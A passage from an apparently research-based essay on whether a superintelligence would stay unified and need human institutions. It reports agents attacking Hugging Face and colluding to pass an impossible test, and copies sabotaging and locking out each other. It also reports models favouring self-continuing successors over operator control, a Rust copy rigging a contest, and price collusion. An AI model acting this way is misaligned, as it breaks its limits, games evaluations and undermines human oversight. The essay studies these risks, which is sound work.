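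The comparison with human agencies is weaker than it looks, because officials have careers and salaries to protect. Two AI departments with the same final goal might disagree about which should get more computing power, but neither would gain from getting it unless it was right.

More worryingly, selection could create unintended rivalry. Suppose half the departments are slightly better at obtaining resources and use those resources to copy themselves, so their numbers grow 1% faster than the others' in each budget round. After 1,000 rounds, they would outnumber the others by about 21,000 to 1. An institution could prevent this by controlling copying, but it would have to keep doing so to stay the same.

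Tivy relies mainly on history, which offers no example of a mind or state that stayed unified and kept its values indefinitely. Forethought answers that past states fell for reasons that need not apply to AI, such as invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and revolts by people whose help the rulers needed. This is reasonable, but ageing may have mattered less than it seems. Forethought itself cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

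### The Löbian obstacle

Tivy's remaining argument is that stable rational agency may be impossible because theorems by Gödel, Löb, Tarski and Turing limit what a formal system can establish about itself. Löb's theorem is the most relevant because it bears directly on whether an AI can trust its successor.

Imagine an agent, A, that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor, B, that follows the same rule. A can't work out everything B will do, because then it would hardly need B. It has to approve B on general grounds:

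1. B will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever B proves is true.
3. So everything B does will be safe.

The difficulty is in step 2. A and B use the same proof system, T, so A would have to prove, within T, that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when it can prove S.

The reasoning is short if one accepts Gödel's theorem that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

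1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system can now conclude that T doesn't prove S.
3. That is the same as concluding that the enlarged system is consistent, because assuming "S is false" leads to a contradiction exactly when T proves S.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent. So assuming "S is false" does lead to a contradiction, and T proves S.

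A can therefore trust B about a safety claim only if A can already prove the claim. If T could prove that every statement it proves is true, including "0 = 1" if it proved that, then T would prove that 0 = 1. A could approve a successor that used a weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, in a paper they announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

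Trusting a successor without good reason doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the result the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it puts off pressing the button because it trusts its future self to do it, so it never presses the button.

Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning. Löb's theorem assumes that a reasoner accepts the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it holds those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic can prove. The standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves. The paper constructs two logics that avoid this inconsistency while describing a fairly human-like reasoner.

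*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces proof with probability. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it has more time to think. The method works like a betting market in which the probabilities are prices, and no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner learns to trust its future self in a weakened sense. Roughly, if it supposes that its future self will give a statement a probability above 70%, it now gives that statement at least about 70%.

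*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work in *Logical Induction*, explains that the reasoner has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. The guarantee holds only in the long run. It also concerns only beliefs, so an agent could trust its successor's mathematics completely and still not know what the successor would do with it. *Logical Induction* describes itself as a first step.

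Löb's theorem may not prevent a reasoner from trusting itself if the reasoner never claims certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers one such reasoner, which makes estimates from rough arguments and revises them when it sees better ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent based on proof has to start from assumed probabilities about the world, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

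Löb's theorem can even help agents cooperate. *Löb-Safe Logics* lists a 2014 paper by Barasz and others on programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. Their proof system can then prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate, so they do. In this simple case a self-reference theorem makes cooperation possible, although Tivy writes that attempts at this kind of cooperation immediately run into such theorems.

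A system could keep its goals through every revision without ever being able to prove that it would, so an obstacle to proof doesn't show that the system is unstable. Similarly, mathematicians can't prove that their usual axioms are consistent without assuming something stronger, yet nobody has found a contradiction in them.

Without the certainty of proof, the system has to rely on tests and estimates, so each successor it approves carries some risk. Whether its goals last depends on whether it can reduce that risk quickly enough from one successor to the next.

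### Parts too far apart to consult each other

The speed of light limits how closely a large system can coordinate. The table shows the delay between its parts and how long a reply would seem to take to a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person.

| Distance | One-way delay | Wait for a reply | The same wait at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth, by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
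| Earth to Mars at their closest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| Earth to Mars at their farthest | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 3 days |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 850 years |

On Earth the delays would be a nuisance, like working with a colleague who takes 20 seconds to answer. On Mars, a system that had to stop a leak or avoid a collision couldn't wait for instructions. The part on Mars would need the authority to act alone, using information that the part on Earth didn't yet have.

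Parts of a superintelligence that act separately can still share goals, just as two doctors in different hospitals can share an aim and treat their patients differently. But if each part also rewrites itself, the communication delay makes it harder to keep them alike. If the part on Earth revised itself every minute, any description of itself that it sent to Mars would arrive 22 versions out of date when the planets were farthest apart.

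The parts could avoid this by revising themselves less often, or by changing their goals and decision rules only after all of them had agreed. Either choice would slow their learning. Forethought expects colonies around other stars to develop different habits but keep the same values. It suggests they carry rules, fixed in advance, for settling any differences if they meet. That would work if the colonies still interpreted the rules the same way.

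### Experiments with models that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to safety training when an AI agent learns on its own. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a collection of software faults three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes but no change to the model's weights, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

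In another experiment, a model trained itself for 200 steps on programming problems it had created, and its safety, measured every 10 steps, gradually declined. Shao and colleagues also tested agents whose records showed which past actions had earned good ratings. In one case, the records led a medical agent to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

These agents were learning to do tasks well, and nothing in the learning process preserved their earlier safety training. The results are good evidence that goals can fade when nothing maintains them, but much weaker evidence about a system that checks its goals after every change, as Forethought proposes.

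*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) did add such checks. A model with 8 billion parameters improved its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness over as many as 20 cycles. A "goal drift index" measured how much the meaning, wording and structure of its output had changed. The index averaged 0.335, below the danger threshold of 0.44, while quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 3.8% in truthfulness.

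This is weak evidence that safeguards work, because a run stopped if its index passed the threshold, and the team had set that threshold after a small trial. The index also measures changes in output, which needn't reflect changes in goals. The paper is also careless in places, giving the share of tasks that settled down as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

The longest of these experiments gives a more encouraging result. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran the experiment 54 times, sometimes asking for a better or happier version of the model and sometimes setting no goal.

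The same core values, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, appeared in all six models' prompts and persisted through the revisions. Two Claude models always decided to stop revising, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let one of the others continue to version 101. The values persisted in that run even though about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt were typically new in each version.

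GPT-4o's stated values stayed stable over 100 revisions of its prompt, as did almost everything else about its behaviour. Stroganov took 20 of its supposed improvements and had a judge blindly compare answers written under the old and new prompts. The judge couldn't reliably choose between them in any of the 20 cases. GPT-5.1's changes made its answers worse in 8 comparisons and better in 3. A system that changes little in practice has little opportunity to drift, so the stability of GPT-4o's stated values is less impressive than the number of revisions suggests. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models acted, and the models couldn't edit their weights, where most of their values presumably are.

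Even 100 real changes without a failure would be a short test. If every change carries the same risk of failure, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3% per change. At a 3% risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 changes is less than 1 in a trillion.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied unity more directly by training copies of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some copies learned that "I" referred to their goal, and others that it referred to their weights, preferences, model family or the single process running at the time. The dialogues contained no wishes or plans.

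Before the training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. After it, those that identified with their goal called a copy "me" 80% of the time and agreed to let one replace them 95% of the time. Those that identified with the running process never called a copy "me" and accepted replacement only 11% of the time. Being identical was therefore not enough to make copies regard each other as one agent, and much depended on how they had learned to think of themselves.

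Hao and Ho then asked each model how it would set up a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose one that followed the human operator. Models that identified with their goal, preferences or family did so in only 41% to 46% of cases, and about as often chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. All of this comes from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, with one training run for each version, so it doesn't show what the models would do if they had the power. But it suggests that an AI trying to preserve itself through its successors could conflict with people trying to keep control of them.

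### Divided or aimless, and still dangerous

A system can lose its original goals or its unity and still keep its abilities. When the coding agent stopped refusing harmful requests, it mattered because the agent could still write code. A country in a civil war has lost its unity, but its weapons still work, so its neighbours are not obviously safer.

Tivy argues that singletons would fail, but he still concludes that AGI, if it works, will cause human extinction. He expects advanced AIs to compete, sometimes fight, and keep only the values that help them survive. His argument doesn't establish that humans will go extinct, because he gives no reason why competing AIs could never find it useful to leave people alive. But it also doesn't support the hope that a superintelligence without human institutions would fall apart harmlessly. Even one that fell apart after ten years could do irreversible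 damage in the first year.

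## What institutions do and whether AI systems could supply their own

People have conflicting aims and can't read one another's minds, yet a city of ten million mostly holds together, partly because it has courts, markets and other institutions. A superintelligence made of many agents, or of copies that had diverged, would face some of the same problems. Whether it would need *human* institutions depends on what each institution does, and on whether that work requires people or only parties that are independent of one another.

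### Four jobs that institutions do

Science rejects false claims partly by replication. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments confirm 80% of the true ideas and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. They now have 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% are wrong. If a second laboratory repeats the work and its chance errors are independent of the first's, it confirms about 64 of the true findings and 2 of the false ones, and only 3% of the twice-confirmed findings are wrong. But if all 45 errors came instead from a faulty chemical that both laboratories buy from the same supplier, the second laboratory confirms all 45, and 41% of the twice-confirmed findings are wrong.

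This calculation requires only that the second laboratory not share the first one's faults, so it also applies if that laboratory employs no people. Zenil and colleagues similarly argue that a machine needn't reproduce scientific institutions but does need some functional equivalent, so that measurements, failed replications and contradictions can still prove its current model wrong.

A court settles a dispute by giving it to a judge who has no stake in the outcome and whose decision both sides will obey. Two AIs could take their dispute to a third AI. Its ruling would settle the dispute only if the loser had to obey it, and arranging that might be harder than finding an impartial judge.

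Markets put scattered knowledge to use. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. A mine closes somewhere, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing which of the two happened. Hayek argued that no central planner could do this as well, because the relevant facts keep changing and often only the person on the spot knows them.

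This argument is weaker for machines than for people, because machines can copy their memories to each other. But they would also have more local knowledge to pass on. If a million machines each recorded a megabyte of observations a second, a central planner would have to take in and act on a terabyte a second, whereas a price is a single number. A large AI economy might therefore still use prices. It would only need agents that know different things and compete with each other to set them, and those agents wouldn't have to be people.

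Institutions also limit the damage any one agent can do. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment, and a constitution may let a court strike down a law. Such checks work only if the second party can refuse and the first can't overrule or replace it. If an AI could edit a copy of itself that was meant to restrain it, the copy would not be an effective check.

None of these jobs requires people by definition, but each requires some form of independence, which might be harder for a system made of copies to supply than intelligence.

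### The argument that intelligence is social

Some researchers think much of what we call intelligence is in institutions to begin with, so institutions do more than keep intelligent agents in order.

François Chollet, who created the Keras library for building neural networks, argued this in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that individual brains are modules in a much larger system. That system already improves itself, and has long done so without an intelligence explosion. As evidence that a brain can do little alone, he pointed to feral children, who grow up without human culture and never develop normal human abilities.

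Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compared children raised without human contact to the brain's visual cortex, which doesn't develop well without visual input. Light was always present as the brain evolved, so there was no need for a brain that could develop without it. Children have likewise always grown up among people. He argued that their dependence on culture doesn't show how much of their intelligence is stored in culture, or that an engineer couldn't build a mind without that dependence.

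People have raised some chimpanzees at home, and none has come close to a child's command of language. Together with the cases of feral children, this shows that neither culture nor the right brain is enough on its own.

Yudkowsky also gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in three days of playing against itself. He saw no sharp difference between this and what humanity did, because civilisation also taught itself: "we didn't learn from aliens." But civilisation had schools, trades and quarrels, and it could check its ideas against the physical world. The comparison suggests that a society of minds can get started without outside teachers, but it is much weaker evidence that one mind could do so without a society.

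Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) update Chollet's view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy later let institutions outlast their members and solve problems that no single member could. The Sumerian grain accounting system worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy. The three authors expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and they think the idea that it will come from a single mind is almost certainly wrong.

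Their history is a little oversimplified. They say that none of the earlier leaps was an upgrade to individual brains, and their first example is that primate intelligence grew with group size. But the research behind that example found that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, so brains and groups seem to have grown together.

### Arguments inside a single model

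Evans and colleagues rely heavily on experiments that two of them helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the long reasoning that models write out before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to several models and used another model to label what happened in each text. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 more often posed questions and answered them (by 35 percentage points), changed perspective (21 points) and reconciled conflicting views (19 points). These figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's texts.

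To find out whether this back-and-forth helps, Kim and colleagues searched a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 for patterns of activity that go with conversation. They picked one that appears with exclamations such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

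They also trained one group of small models on dialogues between several characters, and another on a single voice reasoning through the same problems to the same correct answers. Both groups then practised the puzzles with rewards for accuracy. After 40 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model from the dialogue group solved about 38%, compared with 28% for the same model from the single-voice group. With a second type of model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A model that had neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the first dialogue model, and its reasoning became more conversational along the way, although it wasn't rewarded for that.

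These are good results for a style of reasoning, at least in small models doing arithmetic. But all the "voices" come from one set of weights. If a single model can hold the useful argument by itself, that is a reason to think it needs other agents *less*. Some of the benefit may not even depend on conversation, since strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its result about six more times per problem. (Kim and colleagues' own statistical model attributes roughly a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits.)

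Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. They argue that correcting AI systems one at a time, as a parent corrects a child, won't work for billions of agents. They want defined roles like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom, which stay the same whoever fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program, and a court's AI might check the government's AI. They insist that people stay involved.

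The argument does not seem to guarantee this. If a courtroom works regardless of who fills its roles, an AI could fill all of them. There may be excellent reasons to keep human judges, but they concern whom the court is meant to serve, not whether it can function.

### Agents that share a lake, a queue or a market

Researchers can now test whether groups of AI agents develop workable rules. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents fished a lake that held at most 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they left each month doubled, up to that limit. If each agent took 10 tonnes a month, 50 would remain and grow back to 100, so they could fish forever. If each took 12, the lake would recover to only 80 tonnes, then to 40, and in the third month there wouldn't be enough fish for each to take 12 again.

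Piatti and colleagues tested whether agents run by 15 different AI models could share resources without exhausting them. Most of the models failed, although the agents could talk between harvests, and even the best sustained the resources in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they planned to.

Models have improved a lot since then, but capable ones still have similar problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a computer with limited room for jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

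In a simulated market, the agents cooperated on prices instead of competing. Between three and eight sellers bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, they should undercut each other until the price is close to 10. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they matched each other's prices exactly by reading the public price list. A price set this way still shows what buyers will pay, but it conveys much less of the information Hayek wanted prices to convey. Human markets rely on an outside authority to break up such agreements, and its goals must differ from the sellers'.

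Written rules didn't help much in another experiment. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups got only a general instruction to form teams, some got a list of roles, and some had a chief executive whose assignments the rest had to follow. The games were bad in every case. The model the agents ran on mattered more. Two older models proposed hundreds of changes that clashed and abandoned most of them. Two newer ones avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest, shared files and still merged most of its changes.

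*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports failures that office workers would recognise. One agent acknowledged its partner's objection and delivered an incompatible design anyway. Others left direct questions unanswered or didn't do what they had promised. The researchers had expected fluent English to improve coordination, but it often hid the fact that the agents weren't coordinating.

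These experiments are a weak test of institutions, because the rules were mostly sentences in a prompt. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who successfully share a fishery or pasture usually watch each other and punish cheaters, starting with small penalties. An agent that ignored its chief executive apparently faced no such penalty.

More structure went with better results in a search for software flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to review each other's findings, and had a separate agent decide which were valid. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, compared with 21 flaws and 6.5 million tokens for agents working alone. The comparison favours the group because it could search anywhere, while the lone agents had to stay in assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. But only 12 flaws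 appeared on both lists, so the organised group was finding different ones.

### Pooling knowledge and settling quarrels

Anthropic also tested whether agents can combine scattered knowledge by talking. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

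Human committees make the same mistake, but AIs can remedy it in a way committees can't, by putting everything they know into one memory and letting one agent decide. This makes some meetings unnecessary as long as the facts fit in that memory. If they don't fit, the AIs again face Hayek's problem of making decisions when no single agent has all the relevant knowledge.

Making agents readier to believe a lone dissenter would also make them easier to deceive. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. The risk of a bad reputation also discourages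 people from lying, but an agent that starts each job with no past has no reputation to lose.

In the clearest test of dispute settlement, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The orders couldn't all be carried out, and none of the copies was told about the others. The copies soon assumed that somebody was sabotaging their work, and they retaliated by shutting down each other's programs and locking each other out. With two older models, most of the 120 runs either ended with one copy winning by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although some of these truces came only after one copy had locked out the rest.

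In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies invented a small institution. They agreed to a speed contest between the three languages, ran it, and accepted the result. The copy working in Rust had quietly looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, as a human litigant might. The contest ended the conflict among the agents, but the users had no say in it, and the losing copies gave up on what their users had asked for.

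These copies had enough access to lock each other out. A sensible office wouldn't give three rivals that much access, so some of what looks like bad character may result from bad design. But someone had to notice the problem and change the design, and an AI society without people would have to do that itself.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself without being asked. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they worked together to get a passing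 score anyway. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

About ten hours in, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The agent that started the board sent it a file of notes and findings, and this successor began handing out work. METR's figures suggest a looser structure than the sprawling hierarchy described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments, and only 9 of 30 agents picked at random ever received work that traced back to it. Other coordinators took over as the attack on Hugging Face grew.

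Customs spread among the agents by imitation. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. This time other agents adopted it, and about eight hours later one of them decided to make its own mailbox after looking at another agent's.

The agents also developed rules for shared property. Files could have owners, and an agent could say "hold" to tell others to leave something alone or "veto" to block a plan. Once, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. The owner thanked it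 after coming back. The teammate had followed a precedent, given public notice and allowed a chance to object, which is roughly how common law works.

At other times, the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, and suspected malice. Agents noticed others ignoring holds, but METR describes no penalty for doing so. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, but one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

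Free riding, the usual problem with shared work, hardly appeared. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing. But one agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to put it off for two hours, and another pressed it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds".

The agents on the board were good at correcting some mistakes. When their working environments began to reset without warning, one theory was that they were short of memory. Other agents reported resets with plenty of memory free, and the theory fell out of favour. When somebody predicted the time of the next wave of resets and it didn't come, others quickly said so. But the largest projects on the board rested on a false belief that nobody corrected, which was that a grader would read the full record of how each agent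 had reached its answer. An agent could find out that there was no such grader only by submitting an answer, and submitting ended its run, so it couldn't tell the rest.

The agents were also much more careful with each other than with outsiders. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and a few wrote that it might be unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent before emailing a real researcher, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

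METR relied heavily on AI to read the records and warns that this was often unreliable, so some details may be wrong. Its evidence also covers only a matter of days. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside the board shut them down, and activity then fell sharply. Even so, the practice of signing messages outlasted the agents that started it, which is part of what makes something an institution. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too.

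### How much is a second copy's opinion worth?

Most of the agents on the board ran on one internal OpenAI model. Redwood Research, whose staff worked on the investigation with METR, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents' similarity may help explain their generosity and lack of dissent, though METR didn't test this.

Anthropic also found agents acting alike in smaller ways. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game where each player could cooperate or cheat, all the agents cheated at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

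This matters for checking, because judges who make the same mistakes add little to each other. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. Their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the tests on number sequences described earlier, Zenil and colleagues found correlations of about 0.29 between model families and 0.47 within one, which serve here only as an illustration.

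| Judges | Worth if independent | Worth at ρ = 0.29 | Worth at ρ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

If the correlation between judges is ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.47, a thousand models would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and exact copies looking at the same evidence would presumably do even worse.

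Copies can still check each other when a mistake comes from what one of them has seen. The theory about memory failed because other agents had watched different resets. A mistake in the model itself is harder to catch because every copy has it. An AI society could reduce this problem by training its judges on different data, building them in different ways, or using checks that don't depend on judgement, such as experiments and proof checkers. Whole human professions have also believed the same wrong thing for decades, but a superintelligence, unlike people, could choose how alike its members are.

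A superintelligence would have some reason to make its agents think alike. Such agents trust each other more easily and agree faster, so making them more independent would probably make cooperation harder. Human institutions evolved among people who could not choose how much they differed.

### Would AIs need our law?

Some writers hope that if several AIs wanted law and property among themselves, this would protect people too. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that where everybody depends on stable property, nobody wants theft to become normal, because they may be the next victim. AIs that owned things would therefore have a stake in the existing legal system. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, uses game theory to argue that under present law, humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other, whatever the other did, even though the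 fight would be very damaging. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could build up a habit of small, profitable deals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that AIs will need the rule of law in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise was sincere. If that was too hard, they might redesign themselves so that others could check them, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to act for them. People couldn't do any of this, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a trick. They also argue that an AI that robbed people wouldn't look untrustworthy to other AIs, just as people don't think a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens.

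The disagreement is about whether AIs would see taking from people as the same kind of act as taking from each other. History gives some reason to worry, because people have often respected property within their own group while seizing it from others. The agents on the message board fit that pattern, since they had rules about who owned a file but showed very little hesitation about Hugging Face's files. This is limited evidence, because those agents owned nothing and had no stake in the law. How much protection people could expect also depends on how much AIs still need what people can offer.

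Yudkowsky and Soares describe abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Reading another mind well enough to trust it may be very difficult, particularly if that mind is just as clever and wants to mislead. Even if they are right, they haven't shown that AIs could do without institutions, because a third AI that two others build together and agree to obey is itself a fairly traditional institution. They have, however, given a reason to think that AIs don't need human institutions.

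### Institutions that run on without people

Human institutions might also survive, with AIs gradually taking over the work in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any rebellion or sudden leap in ability. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep them fed, educated and more or less willing.

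The second reason is that firms and states depend on people's work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. A coffee shop's customers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AIs did that work, the money would go elsewhere, and firms would serve whoever had it. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections and courts could keep following their procedures while mattering less and less to the people they were set up for.

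In most democracies, pensioners have plenty of political power even though they do little paid work. But the workers around them are often their own children and expect to grow old themselves, so they have reasons to be generous that AIs would not have. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the deliberate controls to weaken along with the economic ones, because those who profit from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and opinion. They describe a risk and how it might work, but don't estimate its probability.

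If they are right, institutions can keep working after people have lost their part in them, which supports those who think an AI society could hold together. But such a society would lose a safeguard. States that failed to meet basic human needs have tended to collapse eventually, so hunger limited how badly they could go wrong. Hunger was what Ashby called an essential variable, and when it passed a limit, the state had to change. An economy with no workers to feed could let people go just as hungry without being forced to change.

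## Whether AI could run the physical economy without people

An AI society with excellent courts and markets could still lose electricity within days if nothing kept its power stations running. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence. AIs pass if they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

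With hardware like today's, the AIs would have to do at least the following:

- run, repair and eventually replace the power stations and the grid
- mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips
- maintain the buildings that house the chips, and put up new ones
- move materials and parts between all these places
- build and repair the robots that do the work, and the machines that make the robots

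AI systems could postpone some of this by rewriting their software so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those savings would run out. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

No major industry passes even a mild version of this test. A later post in Planned Obsolescence points out that if people stopped all farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero, just as it would have in the year 1000. Cotra defines three milestones for an industry. It reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything without people, however badly, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. She expects AI research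 to reach these milestones before AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power plants.

### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself, because people run the power plants and many parts of the grid can break. The AI's chips would also wear out. The group estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years.

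Suppose the AIs kept the power on but couldn't make chips. If chips lasted six years on average, and a working chip's chance of failing didn't depend on its age, the share still working after t years would be e^(−t/6).

| Years without new chips | Share still working | Left from a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 435,000 |
| 10 | 19% | 189,000 |
| 20 | 3.6% | 36,000 |
| 40 | 0.13% | 1,300 |

A clever system could learn to manage with fewer chips, but each tenfold cut in the number it needs would let it run for only another 14 years. To keep all one million chips running, it would have to make about 460 replacements a day.

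Assuming a constant risk is crude. If every chip lasted exactly six years, none would work after ten. But spare chips in storage would probably fail more slowly, so the system could ration them.

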